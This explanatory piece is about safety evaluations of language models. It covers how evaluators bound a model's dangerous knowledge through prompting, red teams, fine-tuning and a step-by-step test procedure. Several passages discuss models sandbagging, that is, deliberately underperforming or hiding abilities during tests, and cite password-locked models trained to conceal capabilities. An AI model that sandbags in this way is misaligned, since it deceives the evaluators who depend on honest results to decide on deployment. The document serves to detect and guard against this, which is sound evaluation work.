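Some newer tests check multiple-choice answers for consistency. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes a test of whether a model's answers stay consistent when the tester moves or rewords the options, or negates the question. This exposes a model that favours the first option, but it may not expose one that eliminates wrong options, because elimination works just as well in any order. Asking the question again without options is a more direct check of whether the model knows the answer.

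### Concluding that a model lacks dangerous knowledge

A safety evaluator may need to show that a model can't help someone do something dangerous, such as produce a toxin. A low score is reassuring here, but a failure to bring knowledge out is weaker evidence about what the model knows than a success. The evaluator needs an upper bound, a level that the model's performance in real use won't exceed.

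The argument for such a bound has four steps. The evaluator first chooses a measure of risk, for example how much more often novices would complete a dangerous procedure with the model's help. Since nobody can test that directly, the evaluator picks a safer substitute, such as questions about separate steps of the procedure. The third step is to get the model's best possible performance on those questions, and the last is to estimate the original risk from the result. Only the third step depends on elicitation, and it has to cover two sources of danger.

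Some people who use the model will try prompts that the evaluator never thought of. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the model, can stand in for them. Whether this works depends mostly on labour and skill. A hundred full-time specialists can probably search harder than the few individuals likely to misuse a commercial service, but they can't match everyone who might work on a model with public weights over several years, especially as prompting and training methods improve. A company that keeps the weights private can repeat the test when better methods appear.

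The other source is inputs in ordinary use, which might trigger an ability that never appeared in the test, even if no user is trying to find it. A skilled red team may miss such an input, so the evaluator needs reasons to think the model performed at its best during the test.

Evaluators who have used only prompts usually test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to carry out all requests, including harmful ones. They list the possible reasons for underperformance, which are that the model might be sandbagging, still be reluctant to cause harm, or be imitating a typical person who wouldn't know the answer. If one of these affected many tasks, it would also have appeared during the helpful-only training, which would probably have removed it.

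The model could still underperform on only a few important tasks, and the evaluator has to argue separately that this is unlikely. It helps if the model can't work out a strategy for sandbagging, if its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or if it does better on easy questions than on hard ones, as models normally do. None of this is conclusive. Many abilities don't follow a smooth trend, and the next model may be able to plan sandbagging even if this one can't.

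For factual knowledge, ordinary failures of recall also belong on the list of reasons. Helpful-only training makes a model willing to answer, but the models that failed to name a band's bassist in WikiProfile probably weren't refusing. In the invented case, an evaluator who has ruled out refusal and sandbagging may still find only 620 or 800 facts when 940 are in the weights.

Fine-tuning can support a stronger claim, but it rests on three assumptions:

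1. Whatever holds the model back on the test questions also holds it back on the training questions.
2. The training procedure gives a better result for a good answer than for a poor one.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

The first assumption can fail when there are few topics. If an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous topics into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one of them, that topic may well be in the test half. Training would then never penalise the underperformance.

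This is harder with facts, because training on the dangerous facts would teach them to the model, and a high score afterwards wouldn't show what it had known before. Training on other facts avoids that problem but works only if the improvement carries over. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, it carried over for only about a tenth of the test questions.

The second assumption holds more easily for questions with a known answer than for open-ended work, where it is doubtful if the model is better than the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers. The third assumption can fail if demonstrations are too expensive to collect in large numbers, or if the model underperforms so rarely that doing so hardly affects the training result. With reinforcement learning, it can also fail because the model may never give the right answer and so never be rewarded for it, either because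 it avoids the answer on purpose or because it can't recall it. Experiments on password-locked models provide some evidence for the third assumption, but only in models that researchers had trained to hide their abilities.

Simple prompting is still enough for some decisions. If a plain question reliably brings out a dangerous answer without hints in the prompt, the evaluator doesn't need fine-tuning to show that the model can supply it. Prompting can also be enough when users can only send prompts, the evaluator has searched harder for effective prompts than users are likely to, and the company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model.

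It may also be enough when the score is far below the level that would cause concern. Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions, the danger level is 50%, and earlier tests suggest that the evaluator's prompts bring out at least a third of what models have stored. Then the model has probably stored at most about 15% of the answers, and the evaluator can be wrong by a wide margin without changing the decision.

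The weak point of this reasoning is the figure of one third. An evaluator can measure it only on facts the model is already known to have stored, and these will usually be harmless. Developers may have trained the model to avoid dangerous subjects or removed some of the relevant text from its training data, so the figure may not hold for those subjects. An average score can also mislead, because if a procedure has a single difficult step, a model that fails 95% of the questions may still know that step.

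Small tests leave room for error even if the prompts are perfect. If a model gets none of 100 questions right, its true success rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 3% with 95% confidence, because

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A test score measures a model's performance with only one prompt and one set of tools. If the model can search, a closed-book score is weak evidence of what a user could learn from the model.

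A test that uses only prompting is therefore a reasonable basis for a decision that the company can reverse, such as offering a model through a monitored service. It is a poor basis for releasing weights, because nobody can take them back and anyone can fine-tune them later. Gringras and Salahshoor report that the evaluation organisation METR found that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. The UK AI Security Institute treats a benchmark result as a snapshot of one point in time. Both imply that evaluators should repeat tests of dangerous knowledge as methods improve, even if the model stays the same.

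### A test procedure in order of cost

A tester can begin with the cheapest steps and stop as soon as the results support the claim that the decision needs.

1. **Ask every question directly with the default settings.** Record the model version, the date, the exact prompt, the thinking effort and the tools, and count right, wrong and declined answers separately. This supports a claim about one set-up, such as "with these settings, the model answers 62% of these questions". It doesn't support any claim about what the model lacks.

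2. **Check for guessing and caution.** Ask the declined questions again and require an answer. Work out the score for always giving the most common answer, and include some questions about events after the model's training. The tester can then say roughly how much of the score could come from guessing and how much the model was keeping back.

3. **Look for a better prompt.** Try other wordings, solved examples, thinking and generate-then-read. Choose the best combination on half of the questions and score it on the other half. The result is a lower bound on what prompting alone can bring out.

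4. **Turn on search.** This may cost no more than the previous step, and it shows what a user with the same tools can expect. The tester shouldn't count the whole gain as missing knowledge.

5. **Supply source-like text for the questions that the model still fails.** Someone has to find or write a passage for each fact that stops before the answer. For comparison, the tester needs similar passages about events after the model's training. If the model does much better on the older facts, the tester can say that the model has stored many of the facts it failed to state.

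6. **Train the model on other facts and test it again.** Reinforcement learning is the best choice here. If the model improves on questions whose answers the training didn't reveal, and the gain isn't due to formatting or guessing, the earlier prompts missed something. If it doesn't improve, the training may have been too weak.

7. **Run the same steps on a model whose knowledge is known.** The tester could teach a similar model a set of invented facts in ordinary training text, leave out others, and count how many of each the procedure finds. Only with these two rates can a failed search support a claim that a fact is absent, and the claim is still a matter of probability.
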